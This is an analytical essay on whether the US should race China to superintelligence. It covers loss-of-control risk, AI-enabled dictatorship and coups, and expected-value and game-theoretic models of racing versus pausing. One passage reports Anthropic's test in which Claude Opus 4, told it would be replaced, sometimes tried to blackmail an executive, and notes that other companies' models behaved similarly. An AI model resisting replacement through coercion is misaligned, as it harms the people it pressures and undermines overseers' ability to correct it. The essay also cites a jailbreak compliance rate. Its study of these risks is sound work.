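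Scott Alexander had already made a similar point in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex. When OpenAI announced its founding, a journalist asked Elon Musk and Sam Altman whether sharing their work would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs, held by many people, would restrain the occasional villain. Alexander thought they were all worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if Dr. Evil had any usable control over the first superintelligence, because controlling one at all was the harder problem.

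MIRI predicts that building superhuman AI with "present methods" would most likely lead to catastrophe, so who builds it would matter again if the methods improved. Many researchers also think the danger is real but well short of certain. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 25 per cent still has to consider what the winner would do in the other 75 per cent of cases.

This argument is also about superintelligence. A government could run a police state or fight a war with weaker AI that stays under control, and Soares agrees that current systems fail when they appear to try to escape. A hostile government might therefore do great harm before anyone builds an AI that no one can control.

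### Careful and careless builders

Alexander suggested replacing Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. The example is also a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Who builds the AI matters even before anyone has solved the control problem, because a careful builder is more likely to solve it. The reply holds unless the problem is so hard that careful builders would almost certainly fail too.

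Some evidence suggests that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), only 3 of the 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's CAISI found that, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Anthropic's head of policy told a House committee that the same DeepSeek model had refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models had refused 12 and 13.

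These tests measure how easily a stranger can misuse a model, which is weak evidence about whether its developer could keep a much more powerful system under control. Another experiment in Clark's testimony is more relevant. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail the executive, and models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests. Clark concluded that such risks are manageable in America but not in China. The experiment shows that American companies have the problem too, but it gives no reason to think they can manage it.

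American companies publish more about their failures than Chinese companies do, which gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. That probably makes the American companies somewhat safer on average, though most of these comparisons come from Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it criticizes.

The two questions can go into one formula. Let *c* be a winner's chance of controlling its AI and *v* the value of the world it would then create, and count a loss of control as zero:

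cost of losing the race = (own *c* × own *v*) − (rival's *c* × rival's *v*)

The numbers below are invented, with the value of a controlled victory by one's own side set at 100.

| Case | Own chance of control | Rival's chance of control | Value if the rival controls its AI | Cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domineering rival, control easy | 90% | 90% | 20 | 72 |
| Domineering rival, control very hard | 10% | 10% | 20 | 8 |
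| Decent but careless rival | 50% | 25% | 100 | 25 |
| Domineering and careless rival | 50% | 25% | 20 | 45 |
| Cruel and careless rival | 50% | 25% | −100 | 75 |

The first two rows differ only in how hard control is, yet the harm from losing is almost nine-tenths smaller in the second. The third row is Alexander's race, in which losing is harmful even though the rival means well. The calculation depends on the values in the fourth column and on the assumption that one's own victory is worth 100.

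### A dictatorship without enforcers

The main reason for giving a Chinese victory a low value is Aschenbrenner's argument that robotic police and soldiers would never refuse an order. Anthropic likewise argues that dependence on human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes AI tools that a hostile winner might use. Millions or billions of armed drones could follow every citizen. AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so openly. An AI companion with years of information about someone could gradually change that person's opinions. Another system, a "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler on strategy. None of these tools would disobey out of conscience.

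Clark's testimony makes a different argument, that AI built in authoritarian countries will reflect authoritarianism whatever its builders want. Anthropic tested R1-0528 as an online content moderator and found that its decisions reflected the Communist Party's known restrictions. Both versions of R1 also gave harsher ratings to posts criticizing human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. These results are evidence of bias in DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that the bias is inevitable, since developers can retrain a model.

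It is less certain that automated repression would be permanent than that it would be effective. Dictatorships also fall because a ruler dies without an accepted heir or because insiders turn on one another, and robot soldiers would do little to prevent either. Someone must have the authority to command them, and an insider who seized that authority would control the whole apparatus, so the system might far outlast any particular ruler. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls such repression only "potentially permanent".

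It is also unclear how much an American victory would help. China could automate its own police without winning the race. Amodei says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and that several competing powers could each repress their own people even if none could overpower the others. An American victory would prevent repression in China only if America used its lead to deny China powerful AI or to change its government. Otherwise, much of the harm to people in China would happen whoever won, so it shouldn't count as a consequence of losing the race.

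The added harm from a Chinese victory would fall on people outside China. A government can be brutal at home without trying to rule other countries, so this part of the argument requires evidence about Beijing's foreign ambitions as well as its domestic repression. Anthropic points to China's exports of surveillance technology, which have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. Amodei fears outright conquest. Nuclear weapons would make that very dangerous to attempt, but he suggests a country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving them a clear moment to threaten nuclear retaliation. That is possible in principle, though no government has come close to controlling a foreign power in this way.

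### Whether an unchallenged ruler would be cruel

Alexander doubts that a dictator who controlled a superintelligence would have much reason to oppress anyone. On Astral Codex Ten he argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he was afraid they would revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power. There would also be so much wealth that the ruler could give everyone else a wonderful life at almost no cost to himself. Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg are all decent enough to do this, and that the choice between them matters too little to justify any extra risk to human survival.

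Amodei and Alexander reach opposite conclusions partly because they imagine different degrees of power. Amodei's dictator has automated the police but still has enemies, while Alexander's no longer has anyone to fear. A ruler moving from the first situation to the second would have the means to repress people and a reason to do it, since this would be the last chance for anyone to stop him. Even if Alexander is right about the eventual outcome, the years before it could be terrible.

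His argument also assumes that rulers are cruel only when cruelty is useful, and he admits that it relies heavily on making an exception for sadists. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* explains why sadistic rulers may not be rare. People willing to take over the world are more likely than a randomly chosen person to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. *What is malevolence?* argues that there would be a real risk even if the people controlling transformative AI were only as malevolent as the general population, and that they would probably be more so.

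Alexander hopes the ruler would listen to a superintelligent adviser. But according to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, some people's malevolence or ideological fanaticism might survive even a long period of careful thought about what they value. A better adviser would help a ruler who was mistaken about how to make people happy, but if the ruler wanted certain people to suffer, better advice would make that suffering easier to inflict.

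The last row of the table has a negative value because extinction would be better than the worst things a person could do with an obedient superintelligence. If the cruel rival in that row became as careful as one's own side, with a 50 per cent chance of controlling its AI, the loss from its winning would rise from 75 to 100. No one has a good estimate of how likely such a winner is, and neither country can rule one out.

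### A seizure of power at home

The argument about enforcers applies to any government. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the soldiers, police and officials whose help it would otherwise need. Today, a general who wants to overthrow an elected government has to persuade thousands of people to go along. If machines did their jobs, the general might need only access to the machines. Amodei worries that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also notes that such an army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

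American law doesn't adequately protect people from mass surveillance using AI. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Until recently nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The government can also buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk.

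Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to build for a takeover would be illegal or very suspicious. But they use the best models first, know most about them, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. The East India Company took on some of the powers of a state with far fewer advantages. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

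He ranks by severity, but the likelihood of winning matters too. Suppose an American project is four times as likely as a Chinese one to arrive first, and a seizure of power after an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese dictatorship. The two dangers would then be equal if an American victory were a quarter as likely to lead to a seizure of power as a Chinese victory would be to lead to dictatorship. Since American companies are the favourites to arrive before 2030, even a small chance of a coup in America deserves a good deal of attention.

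The risk of a coup also lowers the value of an American victory. If a quarter of controlled American victories ended in a seizure of power worth only 20, their average value would be 80, not 100. The difference between winning and losing in the first row of the table would fall from 72 to 54. A crash programme might make a coup more likely, because it would secretly put the most powerful AI in a few hands during what its leaders regarded as an emergency.

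Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025) goes further and argues that the differences among leaders within each country are far larger than the differences between the two countries. The essay assumes that the AI fully obeys at least one person, and asks whether that person would be a psychopath. Its author finds the current leaders of China, the United States and OpenAI equally unreassuring. In one scenario, AI weakens democracy everywhere. Elites may have first given ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes and revolutions, but AI systems are unlikely to strike and drones are unlikely to side with rebels. The author has only a minor preference for an American victory. He sees a clear advantage in one mainly if superintelligence leaves existing governments almost unchanged, which he considers the least likely of his scenarios.

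The comparison of leaders rests on one blogger's impressions of a few politicians. It also gives too little weight to institutions, which affect who gets control of the AI and whether anyone can take it away. American courts, elections and newspapers can still obstruct a president in ways that have no equivalent in China. That advantage would matter during the transition, before AI had made anyone unchallengeable, but much less if the government had already automated its army without adding new checks.

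Amodei proposes several such checks. A court or legal panel could have the power to switch off autonomous weapons, and the law could ban their use against Americans at home. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. For companies, he recommends independent oversight of the kind that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide. There would be good reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one if strong checks were in place, but otherwise the preference depends heavily on who is in charge at the time.

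### How American aims look from Beijing

Chinese officials don't accept that an American victory would be the safe outcome. The foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering" implies that Americans talk about danger to keep China behind, and Victor Gao's complaint about American dominance reflects the same distrust.

The accusation is convenient for a government that wants fewer restrictions on American chips, but Chinese officials could support it by quoting Americans. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In his later essay he proposes a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to its adversaries and make it increasingly unattractive for other countries to stay outside. Clark told Congress in 2025 that all 18 American intelligence agencies were already using Anthropic's models for government. The people proposing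 these measures see them as a defense of freedom, but the Chinese Communist Party could reasonably conclude that an American victory would threaten its survival.

Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations with China and supports talks on safety. Chinese leaders can't verify those hopes, and Anthropic can't make promises for the US government. Beijing could disbelieve a sincere American promise of restraint, as Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon's promise on biological weapons, and Washington could make the same mistake about a Chinese promise.

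Each side's confidence in its own good intentions keeps the race going. A side that believes its victory would be good for everyone sees its own speed as defensive and thinks the rival has nothing to fear from it. When the rival speeds up anyway, that looks like proof of bad intentions. People in Washington and Beijing can both sincerely reason this way, and neither side can change the other's mind by examining its own motives.

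American companies have done the same to one another. In the interview with Soares, Bateman recalls that Altman justified building OpenAI by saying he didn't trust Google with the dictatorial power AI might bring. Musk warned that AI could wipe out humanity, then started an AI company, arguing that someone else would build it if he didn't. Slate Star Codex described OpenAI's founding as "an act of desperation", possibly Dr. Good's attempt to get ahead of the careless. Eleven years later, OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to win, and the race has more competitors than it would have had if OpenAI hadn't been founded.

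Anyone judging how much worse a rival's victory would be should therefore distrust their intuitive answer. One way to correct for bias is to ask what someone in Brazil or Indonesia would think. They might well prefer an American victory, given China's treatment of the Uighurs, but would probably see a smaller difference than most Americans do. Another way is to ask what limits each side has accepted on its own power that the other side can observe. A law that stopped an American president from using autonomous weapons at home would reassure Americans more than it would reassure China's leaders, who would care more about limits on what the United States could do to China.

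## Weighing the risk of losing against the risk of an accident

By speeding up, a government can become more likely to beat its rival but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. The added risk may outweigh the better chance of winning, even if the rival's victory would be terrible. An expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, helps show what the decision depends on.

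### A worked example

Suppose a government can race or hold back. Its own safe win scores 1, a catastrophe scores 0 whoever causes it, and a safe win for the rival scores *v*. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Government wins | Accident if it wins | Rival wins | Accident if rival wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 70% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0.56 + 0.21*v* |
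| Holding back | 40% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 0.36 + 0.48*v* |

A government that races has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of winning safely, and its rival has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 chance. The same calculation gives the second row. Racing is better if *v* is below about 0.74.

Racing also raises the total chance of catastrophe from 16 to 23 per cent. The government accepts this because, if catastrophe is avoided, racing makes it much more likely to be the winner. If the rival is domineering and its victory is worth only 0.2, racing scores 0.60 and holding back scores 0.46. If the rival's victory is worth 0.9, holding back is better, with a score of 0.79 against 0.75 for racing.

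The example assumes that the rival's only response is to take a little more care when it is under less pressure.

### Which numbers matter most

Each row below changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Racing is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Government's accident risk when racing is 30%, not 20% | 0.48 |
| Rival's accident risk when the government races is 40%, not 30% | 0.67 |
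| Government's accident risk when holding back is 20%, not 10% | 0.89 |
| Rival's accident risk when the government holds back is 30%, not 20% | 0.95 |
| Government's chance of winning when holding back is 60%, not 40% | 0.18 |

Of the four accident risks, the government's own risk when racing matters most, because a government that races usually wins. If that risk reached 49 per cent, racing would be worse than holding back, even against a rival whose victory was as bad as a catastrophe. The rival's risk when the government holds back matters second most. If the rival is equally careless whether or not the government races, racing is better in almost every case.

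The last row makes the biggest difference. A government far enough ahead to win 60 per cent of the time while being careful gains very little by hurrying. The United States may be in that position because it has a large advantage in compute. By the same reasoning, hurrying helps most when the two sides are level. Yet Lawfare argues that the United States and China should race less if they are neck and neck. The formula supports that advice only if a close race also makes accidents much more likely, as Aschenbrenner feared it would.

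An opponent of racing has to show that racing makes AI more dangerous, not just that AI is dangerous. If all four accident risks were the same, racing would be better for any *v* below 1, whether that risk was 5 per cent or 90 per cent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which a catastrophe that both sides would share cancels out of each side's reasoning, and both race however bad it would be.

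*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which caution does reduce the risk. It scores a safe win 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a loss of control −*C*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage and *C* can be greater than 1. On the scale used here,

*v* = (1 − *W* + *C*) / (1 + *C*)

If defeat is worth nothing (*W* = 1), *v* reaches 0.74 when *C* is about 2.9. So with the worked example's percentages, racing stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is about three times as far below defeat as victory is above it. *The Selfish Moratorium* stresses that deciding not to race requires no altruism. A government that cares only about itself can conclude that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a worse enemy than its rival.

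### A simulation of an American-Chinese race

In July 2024 a blogger ran the calculation many thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, and averaged the results. An existential catastrophe scored 0, and success by a joint international project scored about 1. The blogger guessed the inputs, whose averages were as follows.

| Who builds transformative AI | Chance of existential catastrophe | Value otherwise | Expected value |
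|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Joint international project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Racing scored slightly higher than leaving the field to China, at 0.754 against 0.722, which surprised the blogger. The blogger then simulated the United States campaigning for a joint project instead of racing. Campaigning scored 0.748, just below racing, with a 10 per cent chance of success, and 0.774 with a 20 per cent chance. The blogger reported 20 per cent as the threshold, but had tested only those two values. Interpolating between them puts the break-even point at about 12 per cent, which would be much easier for diplomacy to reach.

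The most serious of several problems readers found in the simulation is that a United States that didn't race always lost to China. By the simulation's own numbers, holding back would have been better than racing if the United States still won about a quarter of the time, even with no improvement in its own safety.

Another flaw biased the original program against racing. It drew the two countries' arrival dates independently, so America's assumed one-year lead had little effect, and the averages imply that America won only about 53 per cent of the races. The blogger later linked the dates and reported no perceptible change.

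Some other readers thought the result depended on the blogger's doubt that extra effort would make AI much safer, while others complained of false precision. One pointed out that a country can campaign for a joint project and keep racing until its rival signs.

The blogger had chosen the accident risks to suit a typical reader, but personally put the chance of catastrophe at about 60 per cent, mostly because of races, and at 45 per cent without a race. With those figures, racing scores about 0.35 and holding back 0.47. The simulation is useful for showing how small the margin is, but it gives little reason to prefer racing, since its author's own estimates of accident risk favour holding back.

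### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the fullest case against racing in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing is against a country's own interest, so their case doesn't rely on a government caring about the rest of the world. They think supporters of racing understate the risks, overstate the gains and ignore the alternatives.

On the risks, they list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

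- An AI whose goals conflict with human values takes over.
- Someone uses an obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society collapses.
- People hand over power gradually, because anyone who refuses falls behind competitors.

Even if technical research fully succeeded in making AI safe in time, as supporters of racing often hope, it would remove only the first danger. Dealing with the others requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build, and a race leaves less time and encourages secrecy. Those dangers could also arise years after a country had won.

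Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think racing makes the technical research less useful. Much of it tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the pace of development, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work.

A supporter of racing can reply that better models make better safety researchers, and the paper acknowledges that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned on this. The reply works if safety research speeds up as much as everything else. But companies in a race have a strong incentive to use their best models to build the next model rather than to do safety research.

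The paper argues that a slight lead in AI is probably not enough to dominate a rival. A country might need AI of level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and rivals can prevent such a gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Most AI companies are thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the most determined state spies. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap anyway, but it would also make a loss of control more likely, and if that happened, no country would have the advantage.

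The paper summarizes its argument in four tables of scores, which the table below combines. Each number is what one country gets.

| View | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the gains | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding cooperation or deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

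The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In the last row, a country no longer does better by racing if its rival holds back. But by the paper's scores, a country whose rival is certain to race does better in every row by racing too, getting at least 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. They consider it unrealistic, partly because a rival is less likely to race if nobody is racing against it, and they note that extinction may be much worse than defeat, which could change the order of the scores.

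If the last row's scores were exact, a country should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. The authors intend the scores only as a ranking, so this threshold is only illustrative, but it shows that their argument depends on some trust in the rival or some way to influence it.

### The risk of war

Rendall and colleagues warn that a racing country could be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its AI. The worked example includes defeat and accidents but leaves out war.

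A race could lead to war without anyone planning it. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system known as the "dead hand". AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a conflict believing they would win, for example because one didn't know that the other had already hacked its systems. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

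A country might also attack deliberately. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if they are right, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to be permanently at America's mercy would have good reason to strike American data centres or chip factories first. It might use hacking or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited.

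Better security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the American work, the rival keeps up and the race gains America little. If they can't, the rival may see an attack as its only chance. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival doesn't realize what superintelligence could do. But then, they say, it isn't racing, and America has no reason to race either.
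- America hides its progress, which would be difficult because huge data centres and their power supplies are easy to see.
- The rival thinks it can still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

The first of these is the weakest part of the argument, because a government might want to finish before its rival notices. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to military force, but players in a game don't have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war.

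Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and the United States has risked nuclear war before, over missiles in Cuba.

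Their caution seems right for now, but even a modest risk of war could change the decision. In the worked example, suppose racing adds a chance of a war as bad as any other catastrophe. If the rival's victory is worth 0.5, an added risk of 10 per cent cancels the advantage of racing. If it is worth 0.2, the added risk has to reach 24 per cent. The added risk is the difference between the risk of war from racing and the risk from holding back, which could also lead to war if the government panicked and attacked a rival that was about to win.

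*The Manhattan Trap* also explains why a government might build superintelligence despite all this. In its example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction will go ahead, because the risk of losing control is smaller. If it regarded Chinese dominance as only half as bad as extinction, the two choices would be equally bad. Katzke and Futerman contrast this government with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

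### What a supporter of racing can concede

Someone who favours racing can agree with much of this. The worked example already assumes that racing makes accidents more likely. Some dangers would remain after a victory with obedient AI, but they would also remain after the rival's victory, so they don't count against racing unless racing makes them worse. A supporter can also agree that mutual restraint would be best, and still favour racing if the rival refuses it. *China won't win the AI race* comes close to this view. It accepts that carefully chosen numbers can justify racing when nobody will coordinate, but calls the argument sloppy and such a race deeply regrettable.

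A supporter can admit some doubt about lasting dominance too, but this weakens the case for racing. The rival's victory is less bad if the winner can't dominate anyone, so *v* rises. Suppose the rival's victory is worth 0.2 if it brings dominance and 1 if it doesn't. In the worked example, racing remains better until the chance that it doesn't reaches about two in three.

Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long lead to improve safety is harder to give up. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human goals. If they are right, racing won't bring the extra care that Aschenbrenner promised, and the government's accident risk, which mattered most in the example, may be well above 20 per cent.

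Small concessions can also combine to favour holding back. If a rival's victory is worth 0.2, racing still scores higher after any one of three changes: an even chance that victory brings no dominance, a 30 per cent risk of an accident when racing, or a value of 0.8 for a safe win by one's own side, because it might end in a coup at home. With all three changes, holding back scores 0.58 and racing 0.52.

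## Predicting how rivals respond when one side speeds up

In the worked example, racing raised the government's chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent because the rival did little to stop it. Suppose instead that the rival speeds up just as much. The government still wins 40 per cent of the time, but the accident risks rise to 20 per cent for the government and 30 per cent for the rival. Racing then scores 0.32 + 0.42*v* and holding back scores 0.36 + 0.48*v*, so racing is worse even if the rival's victory is worth nothing. Against a domineering rival, with *v* at 0.2, racing is better only if it leaves the government at least a 48 per cent chance of winning.

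The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what the rival does next. Most attempts to predict this use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. A few researchers have also had people play out a race.

### How a follower limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

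A team gets 1 for its own safe win and 0 for a disaster, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* (the *v* in the worked example), where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety below *s* − Δ. Undercutting the leader in this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, and accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts when

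*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* (its lead divided by the enmity), or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth just under 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for accepting defeat. When the leader's safety is 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut. If the enmity were only 0.25, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent.

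The effect of speeding up depends on how a side does it. A leader that gains capability from better researchers or more chips can put more into safety. If its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead for this reason. But if the follower makes the same gain, the lead returns to 0.2 and neither side is better off.

A follower that narrows the gap without closing it makes things worse for everyone, including itself. If it cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the race's value to the follower falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Even if the follower overtook the leader by 0.1, that value would only return to 0.2.

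The model simply assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so its percentages aren't forecasts. The more useful result is that halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger changes with the number of teams and what they know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2.

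| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make a close finish more likely. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so when μ is 2 the gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Extra teams also raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case they slightly reduce it, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

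More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the table's two-team races, teams that know nothing about who is ahead choose full safety. Learning that its rival is close makes a team less careful, and learning that it has a big lead can't offset this, because the team was already as careful as it could be.

If enmity is low and cutting corners is an effective way to win, making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, publication lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

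In 2013 the three researchers thought real AI teams were almost completely ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Today, public benchmarks rank the leading companies with every new release. The model suggests this makes the race more dangerous on average. But the model includes only teams that are ignorant or correct, and the Americans who feared a missile gap in the 1950s were confident and wrong. Better information would have given them less reason to race.

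### When two states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives two states a simple choice between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins has no chance of causing one. Their choices depend on four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
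- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1
- the cost of losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the winner harder to predict.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ)). If one races while the other pauses, the racing state gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability.

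There are four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, only the laggard races, or there is mutual distrust. Under mutual distrust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to race. The table shows which values of *C* produce each outcome, using the paper's formulas for bitter enemies (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Mutual distrust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
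|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Suppose *C* is 3. When two states are level, they distrust each other, and diplomacy could decide whether they race. If one state leads by 0.2, it pauses whatever its rival does, because it would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused and doesn't want to add a 15 per cent risk. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. A long lead therefore makes only the frontrunner more careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower never wins, so this danger doesn't arise.

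A pair of states moves towards a joint pause if *C* rises, *W* falls or uncertainty grows. When *W* is 1, two states that are level in the race will both pause, without needing to trust each other, once *C* passes 8.9. If *W* falls to 0.7, that threshold drops to 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 but uncertainty doubles, the threshold drops to 2.2.

The effect of uncertainty is less encouraging than it looks. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations a higher σ makes the winner more random, so a state gains less by racing. The model therefore shows that states are more willing to pause when speed does little to decide the winner. It also overstates the benefits of pausing by assuming that a state that pauses has no accidents.

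The paper argues that governments increasingly see *C* as high. It cites open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These show that officials know about the danger. President Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI wins", suggests that the White House still thinks more about *W* than *C*.

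### Racing because the rival is careless

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a shared catastrophe, *C*, makes no difference to either side's reasoning because it cancels out. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster.

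- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Deploying is better by 70, even though the side that does it expects to lose 130. If a disaster meant a loss of 10,000, that side would expect to lose 1,930 by deploying and 2,000 by not deploying, so deploying would still be better by 70. The paper calls the cases in which a side deploys while expecting a loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

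The two papers disagree because they assume different things happen when one side waits. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it might still win. In the suicide-region model, the rival deploys at once with the same risk, so waiting does not make anyone safer. The suicide-region paper defends this assumption on the grounds that the race it models is already under way. It contrasts this with a model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of coming first.

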